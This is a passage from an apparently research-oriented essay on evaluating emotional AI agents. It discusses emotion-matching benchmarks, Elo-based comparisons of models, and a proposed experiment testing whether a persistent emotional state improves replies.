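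The distinction is real, but this example can't test it, because a subdued tone suits the situation and is also what a mirroring agent would produce. Lv and colleagues say the reply succeeds because it "mirrors the user's disappointment". The only failed reply they show is too cheerful. A reply as upset as the user would have no obvious mismatch in tone, although a judge might mark it down for not sounding like a thoughtful person.

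A benchmark could report a separate score for cases where the fitting emotion differs from the user's, such as when the traveller is angry about the train time. This would make it easy to spot agents that do well only when they can copy the user.

The scores themselves come from comparisons between pairs of replies, which Lv and colleagues turn into Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of *D* points should win a share of comparisons equal to

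1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest English rating for emotion matching, at 1,090, and GPT-5 had the lowest, at 653. These ratings imply that DeepSeek-R1 would beat GPT-5 about 93% of the time, but they don't show why. GPT-5 often answered with structured advice and lists of options, so it may have lost as much because of its format as because of its emotion.

A good score for matching also doesn't mean that a model helps people cope. GPT-5 came last of nine models for matching in English but second for emotion regulation, which covers useful ways of dealing with a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the middle for matching and last for regulation. An evaluation of an emotional agent therefore needs to score both.

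In FACET, models that relied on stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" got lower ratings. This also seems to contradict the finding that people like templates, but the comparisons were different. People can prefer a formulaic response to an ordinary person's attempt at comfort and still rate it below a response from a model that responds to the details.

### An experiment on persistence

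To find out whether a lasting emotional state helps, researchers would need to change only whether the state lasts. They could build three versions of an agent with the same model, persona and full transcript, and the same number of requests for each reply:

- a plain version, whose prompt includes a neutral summary of the conversation
- a fresh version, which appraises each message and puts the resulting emotion in the prompt, but carries nothing over
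- a persistent version, which makes the same appraisal and moves a stored emotion halfway towards it.

The plain version controls for extra text and computation, whose benefit the chain-of-emotion study couldn't separate from that of appraisal. Comparing the fresh and persistent versions would isolate the effect of persistence. The appraised valences below are made up, and the persistent agent starts at zero.

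| Message | Fresh version (appraised valence) | Persistent version |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly greeting | +0.2 | 0.10 |
| Anger over the wrong train time | −0.3 | −0.10 |
| Apology and news of the hospital | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| Practical question | 0.0 | −0.15 |
| News that the father is well | +0.7 | 0.28 |

Persistence should help most at the practical question, when the agent still has some concern. It might hurt at the end, when the agent is less glad than the news deserves. An average over the whole conversation could hide both effects, so people should rate each reply as well as the whole conversation.

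Five messages would be too few, so the researchers could write scripts of 30 or more, with quiet stretches between the emotional events. Participants would send the messages as if they were the user. Each message would have to make sense whatever the agent had just replied. Some scripts should describe an event calmly and others should describe the same event dramatically, to measure how much the wording affects each version of the agent.

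Participants would rate how understood they felt, whether each reply fitted the situation and whether the agent still seemed like the same character. At the end, they would choose a version to keep using, because ratings and choices can differ. The traveller might also state a wrong departure time while upset, to test whether a more sympathetic agent becomes less accurate. A separate program would check that the stored emotion affected the replies, since some models drift from an assigned mood.

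The experiment would need more people than most studies of emotional agents have had. Zhao calculated that detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% probability requires about 176 people per group. Three groups would need about 530 people, or fewer if each person tried every version in random order. Counting every message as an independent observation would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

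If persistence helped in the scripts, a second stage could test it in real use for several weeks. One group's agent would keep its emotional state overnight, with some fading, and the other group's would start each day at its persona baseline. Both versions should remember the same facts about the user, so that the effects of better memory aren't mistaken for the effects of persistent emotion.

The version with a stored mood might do no better than the fresh one, since both can still read the earlier hospital message. The researchers could then repeat the test with the older messages deleted, to see whether a stored mood helps only when that text is missing.
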